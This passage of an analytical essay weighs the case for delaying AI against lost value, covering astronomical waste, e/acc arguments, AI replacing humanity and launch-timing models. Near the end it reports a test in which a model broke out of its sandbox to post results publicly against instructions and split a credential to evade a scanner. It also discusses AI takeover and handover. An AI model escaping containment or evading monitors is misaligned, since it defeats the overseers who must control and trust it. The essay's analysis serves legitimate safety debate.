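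When asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast for his own estimate of the risk, Verdon said he does not have one. He argues that civilisation is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures. But his argument about chaos, if correct, rules out an estimate near zero as well as one of 20 percent.

He also asks people who fear AI to trace the steps that would lead to catastrophe and give each one a probability, and he says the chain very often includes a highly unlikely step. The request is reasonable, and long chains do deserve suspicion. But if each of ten steps has an even chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the probability of the whole chain is about one in 1,000, which is a million times λ. To bring the total probability of catastrophe below one in a billion, Verdon would need every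 possible route to include much less likely steps.

Verdon does take one danger seriously, that a few companies and a government could gain sole control of AI and use it to rule everybody else. He calls this one of the biggest existential risks. He thinks that heavy regulation makes it more likely, because large companies help to write the rules and smaller competitors struggle to comply. If he is right, slowing AI through regulation could increase existential risk, and a total utilitarian should oppose it for that reason. This argument does not rely on any loss from leaving the stars unused. It also bears more on who controls AI than on how fast AI develops, since a few companies could monopolise it whether development is fast or slow.

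Verdon relies on markets to keep AI safe. He thinks whoever deploys a system should be liable for the harm it does, and that customers will avoid unreliable products. These incentives are strongest for failures that customers notice and survive. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster a thousand times larger than its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

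Verdon and his colleague support competition in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more between its members. They infer that society should encourage many different experiments and resist rules that suppress variety. This is good advice when failures are small and the rest of the population survives them. Investors with stakes in a hundred start-ups can afford for ninety to fail. But we have only one civilisation, and if an experiment destroyed it, there would be no others to select from.

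### If nobody can reduce the risk

One can also defend speed by granting that extinction would be far worse than delay but denying that anyone can make it less likely. On this view, few disasters could cause extinction, since even a nuclear war would leave survivors, and nobody knows which policies would help with those that could. To prevent a war, for example, we might strengthen the weaker side so that neither dares to attack, or strengthen the stronger side so that the weaker one gives in. Most remedies also depend on politics, which altruists rarely control. Settling space sooner would then be the best remaining goal, even though each year gained is a tiny share of the future.

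The reasoning is sound that if nothing we do changes the risk, only λ matters, and it favours speed. But not knowing which of two policies is safer is different from knowing that they are equally safe. Suppose someone thinks that a year's delay would either lower existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point or raise it by the same amount, and puts the chance that it would lower the risk at 50.0001 percent. The expected cut in risk is then two in a billion, which is twice the loss from waiting. Uncertainty about whether delay helps is therefore a reason to investigate, since its effect on risk will almost certainly matter more than the starlight lost by waiting.

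The same doubts apply to bringing settlement forward. Politics affects space programmes and AI policy as well as war, so anyone who thinks altruists have too little political influence to prevent a catastrophe has to explain how they could have enough to hasten settlement. Supporters of this view might reply that colonies would protect civilisation from a collapse on Earth. If so, reducing existential risk is possible after all, and that protection would be a much better reason for haste than the starlight that goes unused during a delay.

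### Following the will of the universe

Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics does not depend on estimates of risk. It draws on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", which suggests that when an outside source supplies matter with energy, the matter is more likely, other things being equal, to end up in arrangements whose formation absorbs and dissipates more energy. Verdon concludes that the universe favours growing civilisations and that we should promote this tendency.

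*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but argues that it cannot support such a broad conclusion. England compares how likely a system is to reach each of two states. A state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the process leading to it is easier to reverse, if reaching it dissipates more energy on average, and if that amount varies less from one path to another. Verdon's conclusion relies on the effect of average dissipation, which the other three factors can outweigh.

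The essay describes a tree sealed off so that only light and heat can pass. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on leaves or bare soil, so the tree gains no advantage from dissipating energy and will probably die and rot eventually. Mercury intercepts roughly as much sunlight as the Earth but has no life. The theory also requires an outside source of energy, which the universe as a whole does not have, as far as anyone knows.

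Verdon's premise also differs from Bostrom's. Stars turn free energy into entropy without any help from us, so a civilisation would be unnecessary if that were all the universe "wanted". Bostrom regrets that the energy dissipates without benefiting anybody. Verdon and his colleague do write of converting energy into "utility", but thermodynamics does not determine what is useful or to whom.

Even if the universe did favour growth, it would not follow that we should. The essay points out that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", and people were right to resist it. Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which we obey whether or not we believe in it. But if physics made expansion inevitable, nobody would need to promote it, and a ten-year pause could not prevent it. If people can choose whether to expand, they need a reason to do so.

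Verdon sometimes gives a reason, as when he told Fridman that the process which produced us "is good and we should keep it going". This states a value outright, so it avoids deriving a duty from a fact. But he then has to defend that value, just as Bostrom has to defend the value of additional happy lives, and he cannot use physics to do it. Someone who wants the process to keep going should also fear its end far more than a year's delay.

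He also argues, more practically, that groups that grow will dominate the future and those that hold back will be left behind. That could be a good reason for one country not to pause alone, but it does not show that all countries should go faster, because none would fall behind if they all slowed down equally.

### Torres's criticism of both camps

Torres regards both accelerationists and longtermists as dangerous and describes their quarrel as a "family dispute". Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics, and many of them want to slow AI down. According to Torres, the two camps have almost the same vision of the future. Both hope for an enormous population spread across many galaxies, and both would accept non-biological successors, provided they are conscious. Ord, a longtermist, proposes a fourth type for the Kardashev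 scale, a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole affectable universe. Accelerationists want to maximise energy use, which Torres observes may also be the best way to maximise what longtermists value. The camps disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is and whether governments should restrain it.

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group these views with several related ones, including transhumanism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan partly agrees. Andreessen thinks that delaying AI costs lives, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, yet both assume that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but agree that citizens should elect their leaders. However, Brennan objects that Torres treats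 anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many people worry about AI without wanting to settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

Torres is right that the two camps rarely argue about the premise they share. Brennan defends concern for future people by pointing out that climate policy mostly benefits people not yet born. That example supports improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. But the claim that unused starlight is a tragedy depends on the more controversial view that creating additional people matters.

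Rejecting the view that unborn lives count would not save the argument that delay wastes starlight, because the lives lost through delay would stop counting along with those lost through extinction. Torres rejects the cosmic vision and, as Brennan notes, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* is more dismissive, calling both philosophies a "thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's usual impulses. Verdon runs an AI hardware company and Andreessen invests in technology, so both stand to gain if AI develops quickly. That is a good reason to check their claims about risk against those of people with less at stake, but it does not show that the claims are false.

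### The movement in 2026

By 2026 far fewer people were using the e/acc label online than in 2023 and 2024, and some observers considered the movement finished. One explanation is that it was no longer distinctive once almost everybody agreed that AI was important. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, also describes a faded movement, but he mainly means an older, left-wing accelerationism. Its supporters hoped technology would take society beyond capitalism, whereas Verdon and his allies want more capitalism.

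The leading figures have not publicly changed their minds. On the first day of 2026, Andreessen's investment firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 discussion of his manifesto. Verdon was still arguing for acceleration that year in Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for a documentary. The interview includes a debate about pausing AI.

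Some of the movement's conclusions have also spread beyond it. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) argues that beliefs once found on the fringes of the technology industry now shape mainstream discussion. Her main example is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the claim that the industry is about to create superintelligence. She considers it hype to say, as proponents do, that building superintelligence as quickly as possible is a moral imperative because it would solve all of humanity's problems. That reasoning is closer to Andreessen's promise of lives saved than to Bostrom's concern about unused starlight.

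## Whether AI that replaced humanity would realise the lost value

In an essay posted on the EA Forum on 26 January 2026, Barnett argues that Bostrom's reasoning doesn't apply to AI, even if it holds for an asteroid. He calls this his most important objection. An asteroid big enough to kill everybody might also end any chance of complex life evolving again on Earth and spreading through space, so deflecting it makes it more likely that somebody will eventually use the stars. AI systems that killed humanity would presumably still be running afterwards, and would probably build their own civilisation, which could settle the galaxies that people would otherwise have settled.

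Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but one after which the cosmic future would remain. He concludes that we should weigh the risk of AI killing people against the lives AI could save. He thinks any system powerful enough to wipe us out could just as easily cure ageing. A commenter called Aaron disputed the "just as easily", arguing that curing ageing is a narrow target, whereas an AI might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any sufficiently large goal.

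The argument covers only catastrophes that AI survives. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI can maintain itself. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too.

The asteroid is also a less extreme case than Barnett suggests. Suppose intelligent life evolved again 300 million years after the impact. If the future is worth the same amount each year for a billion years, the second civilisation could still realise 70 percent of its value. Aliens might also use some of the galaxies. An AI civilisation with no value of its own would be worse than the asteroid, because it would occupy the galaxies and keep latecomers out.

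### What Bostrom's definition covers

Barnett says the 2003 argument was specifically about risks that would permanently eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers events that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life.

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" supports Barnett's argument, because it includes AI built on Earth. So does Bostrom's abstract, which equates safety with "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". An AI that settled space would meet that description, and Bostrom did not require the settlers to be biological.

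The words about potential count against Barnett if the AI civilisation is as worthless as Bostrom's paperclip factories would be. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses "bang" for sudden extinction and "shriek" for an advanced future that realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.

Bostrom lists a superintelligence with faulty goals under both bangs and shrieks. In his example of a bang, somebody asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device. Barnett could fairly reply that this is a shriek because the machine is itself intelligent life from Earth, but a shriek is still an existential catastrophe.

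If an AI civilisation were half as good as the future humans would have guided, people could disagree about whether the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life had been "drastically" curtailed. But a total utilitarian would consider the loss as bad as a 50 percent chance of extinction.

### How close the two futures would have to be

To clarify the disagreement, let *f* be the expected value of a future run by AI that has replaced humanity, divided by the expected value of a future that humans guide. *f* is 0 if the AI future is worthless, 1 if the two are equally good, and above 1 if the AI future is better. A future counts as human-guided even if most of its minds are digital, provided that people had a say in what those minds are like.

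An AI takeover then loses 1 − *f* of the future's value. When takeover is otherwise unlikely, the break-even delay for a cut of Δ*p* in takeover risk becomes

break-even delay ≈ Δ*p* × (1 − *f*) ÷ λ

The table assumes that λ is one in a billion.

| *f* | Gain from cutting takeover risk by one percentage point | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 5 million years |
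| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million years |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 100 million | 10 years |
| 1 | nothing | none |
| above 1 | a loss | none |

Even if AI successors would achieve 99 percent of the value humans could (*f* = 0.99), a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of takeover would be worth a delay of 100,000 years. A ten-year delay that achieved this cut would be a mistake on cosmic grounds only if *f* were above 0.999999. If the delay cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, the threshold would be 0.9999.

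Denkenberger, commenting on Barnett's essay, similarly argued that replacement is a local disaster only if the AI and human futures are almost exactly equal in value, to within one part in a billion and probably far less. With 5 × 10⁴⁵ potential digital lives in the supercluster, the deaths of eight billion people would outweigh the difference in value between the two futures only if that difference were less than about two parts in 10³⁶.

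Denkenberger shows that the two futures probably differ greatly in value, but not which is better. Suppose someone thinks *f* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The futures differ in value either way, but the expected *f* is 1, so preventing a takeover gains nothing on average. Barnett came close to this position in an older essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where he judged that aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian. But for the expected *f* to be within a millionth of 1, the arguments on each side would have to balance almost perfectly.

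Even a perfect balance would leave a reason to prevent takeover, because people who stay in control can study the question and hand over to AI later if that looks better, whereas nobody can undo human extinction. In the example above, if people always found out which case they were in and chose accordingly, the human-guided future would be worth 1.25 on average, and *f* would fall to 0.8. If they handed over in only a tenth of the cases where they should, *f* would be about 0.976, and a one-point cut in takeover risk would still be worth about 240,000 years of delay.

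### Whether the successors would be conscious

An AI civilisation might build astonishing things and contain nobody who feels anything. Barnett quotes Bostrom's name for this possibility, "a Disneyland without children". If only conscious experience matters, *f* would be 0. (Some utilitarians care about satisfying preferences instead, and might value an AI's preferences even if it were not conscious.)

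Barnett thinks the worry rests on an unjustified assumption that brain tissue is special, and he argues this more fully in an older essay. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if both animals are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once. Many theories also describe consciousness as a kind of information processing. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that it arises when a system makes information available to many of its specialised parts, which a computer could do. Barnett adds that AI trained to cope with complex physical environments might face the same pressures that made animals conscious.

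The octopus is good evidence that consciousness evolved more than once among animals. It is weaker evidence that machines could be conscious, because octopuses and humans both have neurons and both evolved to keep a body alive. One can also doubt that a particular AI would be conscious without thinking that consciousness requires biology. Perhaps some computers can be conscious, but the most energy-efficient designs are not.

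Verdon and his colleague expect competition to solve this problem, since they think unconscious intelligence would lose to conscious minds. They offer no evidence for this, and the opposite is just as easy to imagine. If consciousness used energy without improving performance, competition would remove it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom feared that competition could similarly eliminate everything we value, because the winners of a race to settle space might be those that use all their resources to send out more probes.

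Conscious successors might also be unhappy. Hunger and fear helped our ancestors survive, and pain at failure might similarly make an AI work harder. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, imagined AIs whose agony subsides only when humans approve of them, and others with brief mental states that begin and end with each task. If the suffering outweighed the happiness, *f* would be negative, and replacement would be worse than an empty universe.

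How much the chance of unconscious successors lowers *f* depends on why they would be unconscious. A 10 percent chance would not reduce *f* to 0.9 if the reason were that no computer can be conscious, because a human-guided future would then lose its digital minds too. Only biological people would be left, and on Bostrom's estimates there would be 10¹⁵ times fewer of them. This case therefore adds very little to the expected value of either future, compared with the case where digital minds are conscious.

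*f* would be much lower only if machines can be conscious and people are more likely than a rogue AI to create conscious ones. Barnett doubts the second condition. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he predicts that whether working AIs are conscious will depend mostly on economic efficiency, whoever is in charge. He may be right about most of them, but if human choices raised the number of happy conscious minds by just 1 percent, *f* would be 0.99.

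### What an AI that took over would want

The standard example of a worthless AI future is a universe full of paperclips. Barnett replies that the AIs making the paperclips might enjoy their work. Many people want a luxury wristwatch, and getting one can make them happy, even though it seems to him no worthier a goal than a paperclip.

That is a fair reply to anyone who calls a future worthless merely because its goals look silly. But the value of the future would depend on how many minds the paperclip project needed. If one contented AI ran each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, there would be 20 billion happy minds, whereas Bostrom's estimate for a single supercluster is 10³⁸ at any one time. Unless each of the 20 billion had an almost unimaginably good life, *f* would be close to 0.

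Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks people compare AI to children too readily. He finds it just as realistic to compare AI to companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett expects AI to be more like humans than such a company would be, because developers train it largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. He grants that an AI could learn these ideas without caring about any of them.

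Using ordinary AI systems to estimate *f* is also a problem because the relevant systems are ones that have killed eight billion people, or at least let them die. In his 2026 essay, Barnett describes current models as genuinely ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations. If he is right, a takeover is less likely, but if one happened anyway, that would show that the AI responsible was not like that. It might still treat other AIs well, as conquerors have often been kind to their own people, but its treatment of us would be a reason to think that less likely.

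An AI that cared about everyone's welfare would have little reason to get rid of us. Leaving the Milky Way to humanity would mean giving up one galaxy in 20 billion, about as much as the universe's expansion puts out of reach in three months. So a total utilitarian who is enthusiastic about AI successors should still hope that they share the universe with humanity.

### Whether people would do any better

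A low opinion of humanity raises *f*, because it lowers the value of the future that AI would replace. Barnett's older essay gives several reasons for a low opinion, at least by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Many want to keep wild land wild, even where data centres could support huge numbers of happy digital minds. Barnett expects that if AI does what people want, they will spend most of the proceeds on themselves and their families. He accepts that a utilitarian might therefore prefer unaligned AI, even if it led to human extinction.

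In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad also find it far from obvious that we should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

Barnett thinks that people who resist this conclusion often value the human species itself, as well as its members. He calls this view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist. Someone who holds it might accept a hundred-year delay in curing ageing to make human extinction one percentage point less likely, although billions of people would die during the delay. Even if this criticism is right, it does not apply to everyone who thinks *f* is below 1, because someone who is impartial between humans and machines could still expect an AI that seized control to use the stars badly.

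*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent case for AI successors. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that AI could become wiser, faster and more virtuous than any human decision-maker. People would probably go on making serious moral mistakes even if AI explained the mistakes to them, because they rarely act on moral advice that they find strange.

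The essay compares three kinds of future. In the best, civilisation follows the correct moral theory, if there is one. In the second best, it follows a compromise between reasonable theories. The third is "unguided" and resembles the present world, where hardly anybody tries to use resources in the best possible way. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10 percent of the best future, and the unguided world less than 10 percent of the compromise. On these guesses, if human control leads to the unguided world, AI successors that follow the correct moral theory could do more than a hundred times better.

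These figures are guesses, and they rely on the controversial idea that small moral errors would waste most of the future. Even if we accept them, they do not support letting AI take over as soon as it can. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over the most important decisions only to systems that people have tested on less important ones, and only with strong evidence that they are not scheming. The systems would also need to have coherent aims and be willing to change their values for good reasons, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models are not coherent enough. Bentham's Bulldog also warns against amoral, profit-maximising AIs taking control of most of the world's resources, a scenario similar to Christiano's automated PepsiCo.

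If the guesses are right, a good handover would be worth waiting a very long time for. Suppose the unguided world is worth 1 unit, and a good handover is worth 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening. Raising the chance to 11 percent would increase the expected value of the future by about 9 percent, which would justify a delay of about 90 million years. However, Bentham's Bulldog worries that measures to prevent a handover now could make it less likely ever to happen. On the same assumptions, a delay with that effect would do great harm.

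### Whether preventing a takeover would last

Barnett argues that even someone who thinks *f* is low needs evidence that delay would permanently improve the future, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. He said Denkenberger's calculation treats preventing a takeover today as if it secured human control for billions of years. If people will eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover now only extends their control for a very short time by astronomical standards. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, agreed that the difference might become negligible in the long run. He asked whether the dinosaurs would have objected to their extinction, which may have helped mammals and eventually humans to emerge.

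Denkenberger answered that he also expects humanity to lose control eventually, but that Barnett's argument holds only if this is certain. He thinks the stakes would still be astronomical if the probability of losing control were 99.9999999 percent.

To test this, let *q* be the chance that a takeover prevented now never happens later. The gain from reducing the risk becomes Δ*p* × *q* × (1 − *f*). Suppose *f* is 0.5 and a delay cuts the present risk by one percentage point. If *q* is 1 percent, the cut still offsets the loss from 50,000 years of delay. With Denkenberger's most extreme figure, *q* is one in a billion, and the cut offsets less than two days. It would still save more than 10³⁴ lives in expectation, so he is right that far more than eight billion lives would be at stake, but a week's delay would lose even more.

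For a ten-year delay to be worthwhile in this example, *q* only has to be more than two in a million. People who got through the transition with aligned AI would have a powerful means of preventing later takeovers. Early choices might also last because, as Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks*, a race to colonise space could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun. Bentham's Bulldog expects human values to change dramatically over long periods whatever happens, which supports Barnett. But rejecting the delay on these grounds requires being at least 99.9998 percent sure that nothing we do now will last, which is a much stronger claim than that values will probably drift.

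Barnett also treats the loss of human control as a single outcome that can come sooner or later, but it could happen in different ways. People might hand power to AI systems a century from now after long testing, or lose it much sooner to systems that nobody understood. Machines would end up in charge either way, but their values and their use of the galaxies could be very different. Denkenberger allows for this when he says that the humanity he wants in control need not be biological. To meet Barnett's demand, then, a delay needs some chance of making a lasting difference to what humanity's successors care about, even if it doesn't keep humans in charge forever.

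A delay could also do lasting harm, for instance if careful developers waited while careless ones caught up. In the example above, if the possible harm and improvement were equally large, the probability of lasting improvement would have to exceed that of lasting harm by at least two in a million to justify the delay.

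## Whether delaying AI lowers existential risk or raises it

Someone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion and cares only about minimising existential risk can still want AI sooner. Superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, so waiting could be riskier if the world is dangerous enough without it.

The transition risk should fall during a delay as researchers learn how to launch superintelligence safely. Meanwhile, background risk, the risk of catastrophe from other causes, accumulates with each year without superintelligence.

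### When to launch

Damon Binder described a minimal model of this choice in 2021. It assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they decide to, that a successful launch permanently ends the background risk, and that only humanity's survival matters.

Suppose the transition risk is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. The background risk is 0.1 percent a year. If people launch after *t* years, then

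chance of survival = 0.999ᵗ × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9ᵗ)

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch itself.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving until launch | Transition risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 7.0% | 92.1% |
| 29 | 97.1% | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
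| 100 | 90.5% | 0.0005% | 90.5% |

The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of transition risk and adds less than a tenth of a point of background risk. Each later year removes less, because less transition risk remains. The best time to launch is after about 29 years, when another year of waiting would add as much risk as it removed. The exact year matters little, since launching after 20 or 40 years instead would lower the chance of survival by at most 0.6 points. But after about 220 years of waiting, humanity's chance of survival would be no better than if it had launched at the start.

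Bostrom summarises Binder's result as a rule: launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here means the chance of surviving the launch. If the background risk is *b* and the transition risk falls at a steady rate *k*, the transition risk at the best moment is

*b* ÷ (*b* + *k*)

A 10 percent annual fall corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105, so this comes to 0.001 ÷ 0.106, or about 0.9 percent. The starting risk does not appear in the formula, so someone who thinks the transition risk is now 50 percent should also wait for it to reach 0.9 percent, which would take about 38 years.

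Astronomical waste has almost no effect on the best launch date. Including a yearly loss from waste (λ) of one in a billion moves that date forward by about five minutes, and a λ of one in a million moves it forward by three and a half days. If there were no background risk and unused starlight were the only loss from waiting, the best delay would be about 160 years.

Background risk gives accelerationists a much better argument than lost starlight does. When lost starlight (λ) was the only harm from waiting, a large enough safety gain could justify a year's delay unless the risk from AI was already below about one in a billion. In this model, with background risk included, someone who thinks the transition risk is already below 0.9 percent should launch immediately.

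### How the inputs change the wait

Ord estimates existential risk over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18 percent a year. That includes the risk from AI, so his figure for all other risks must be lower, and 0.1 percent a year is a reasonable illustration. The rate of safety progress is harder to estimate because nobody can yet measure the transition risk, let alone how quickly it is falling.

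All the cases below start from a transition risk of 20 percent.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 51 years | 0.09% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 7 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9% | 84% |
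| 0.1% | 0.3% | none | 20% | 80% |

A higher background risk always shortens the best wait, and above about 2.6 percent a year it would be best to launch at once. If safety progress were slower, so that the transition risk fell by 1 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the best wait would be longer because the risk would take longer to reach a tolerable level. If progress were slower still, the best wait would be shorter, and below about 0.4 percent a year there would be no point in waiting.

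If background risk never falls on its own, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence, since extinction is otherwise certain in the long run. This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else will make civilisation safe.

A government might launch superintelligence sooner than is best for humanity, because it also worries about its own survival. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would accept a transition risk of about 9 percent. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, by making superintelligence just safe enough for such a government to launch. This would happen only if someone more patient would otherwise have launched first, at a lower risk.

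The assumption that success ends the background risk may also be wrong. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies along with useful ones, while defences often depend on institutions that change slowly. For example, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, and much of that safety comes from building materials, fire codes and fire detection rather than from safer matches.

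If a launch would bring new dangers whenever it happened, those dangers are effectively part of the transition risk, and delay would help if institutions used the time to prepare. Superintelligence might remove only some of the existing dangers. If it removed half of the background risk, and the other half persisted for a time with or without a launch, the optimal delay would rise from 29 years to about 36.

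### Whether growth makes humanity safer

In Binder's model, only superintelligence can change background risk, but economists have studied whether ordinary growth might also reduce it. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, society divides its research between producing more goods and making life safer. As Bostrom explains, humanity may now be advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth might raise the risk in the near term but end this dangerous phase sooner.

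Suppose the dangerous phase would last 100 years, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year. The total risk would be about 9.5 percent. If growth were twice as fast, the phase would last 50 years, and even if the annual risk rose to 0.15 percent, the total would fall to about 7 percent. Doubling the growth rate would raise the total risk only if it more than doubled the annual risk.

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell develop the argument further in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They find that faster technological development usually lowers total risk, partly because humanity spends less time at each level of technology. Faster development also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. If society chooses its policies well, annual risk first rises with technology and then falls.

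Spending less time at each level of technology reduces a continuing danger, such as a standoff between nuclear powers, but not the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. Hurrying could make the launch more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research. The economists' argument fits growth that makes societies richer without bringing the launch forward much better than it fits a race to build superintelligence.

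According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones (2024) imagines a utilitarian planner who chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

For example, suppose that the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Call present consumption 1, and suppose a year of life at that level is worth 6 units. If this value rises with the logarithm of consumption, each year of growth adds 0.1 units to it. The expected loss from a 1 percent risk is at first only 0.06 units, so the planner should accept the risk. The planner should stop only after 40 years, when a year of life is worth 10 units and the expected loss equals the gain. People would then be 55 times richer, and the planner would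 have accepted a 33 percent chance of extinction.

If extra consumption loses its value faster, a year of life might be worth 7 − 1 ÷ *c*, where *c* is consumption. A year is still worth 6 units today, but no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7. In this case, the planner should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 percent. Jones finds that the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

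Neither calculation accounts for a future much larger than the present. For a total utilitarian who expects civilisation to last a billion years, a 1 percent existential risk is an expected loss of ten million years, and no rise in consumption on Earth could make up for that. Jones's model also assumes that waiting does not make AI safer, so it can show how much danger prosperity might justify, but not whether a delay would reduce the danger. Bostrom notes that Houlden (2024) explores versions in which pausing brings safety progress.

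### How a delay can fail

In the 29-year case, the transition risk falls as time passes. In practice, lowering that risk requires safety work, which a delay could interrupt.

#### Learning from use

Barnett doubts that delaying AI would reduce existential risk by much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. He thinks pausing AI development would mostly interrupt this process.

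In the 29-year case, a pause would be harmful only if it stopped safety progress almost completely. If progress during a ten-year pause cut the transition risk by only 1 percent a year, that risk would still fall from 20 percent to about 18 percent, while the background risk would add about 0.8 percentage points. But Barnett also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. If the transition risk is only 1 percent, waiting a year is a mistake unless it removes more than about 10 percent of that risk. His two claims together therefore make a much stronger case against delay than the claim about learning does alone.

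OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of learning from use. OpenAI staff had been trying out a model that could work by itself for long periods. In one test, they told it to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another, it split a security credential in two so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's checks before deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour.

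OpenAI then paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged everything that got through to be minor. OpenAI later restored limited access.

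Barnett is right that laboratory tests can miss problems that appear in use, but people can learn from accidents only if they survive them. The episode also supports pausing, because the staff learned from a small, closely watched deployment and stopped it while they made repairs.

#### Stockpiled computing power

Bostrom warns that computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving while a pause prevents anyone from using them to build more capable AI. If the computing power available for training doubled each year, a three-year pause would end with an eightfold jump. AI could then advance explosively, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to build dangerous systems on home computers, which governments could hardly control.

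Governments could reduce the problem by lifting a pause in stages, or by limiting the production of AI chips as well. Limits on computing power alone would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the AI evaluation group METR who thinks these gains account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. A limit based on what models can do would still apply if better algorithms reduced the computing power they needed. One possible measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use to compare models.

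#### Less careful developers

When a careful developer pauses, a careless one may catch up. Suppose the leading developer would launch with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe today, or 8.1 percent after two more years of safety work, while its rival would launch with a 20 percent risk. The two-year pause lowers the overall risk only if the chance of the rival launching first is below about 16 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, pausing raises the risk from 10 percent to nearly 12.

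Developers could avoid this by all pausing together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, who argue that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They want every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability, but they have not said what those levels should be. OpenAI also says it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will find it hard to control the pace of the technology at all, let alone get every leading developer to agree.

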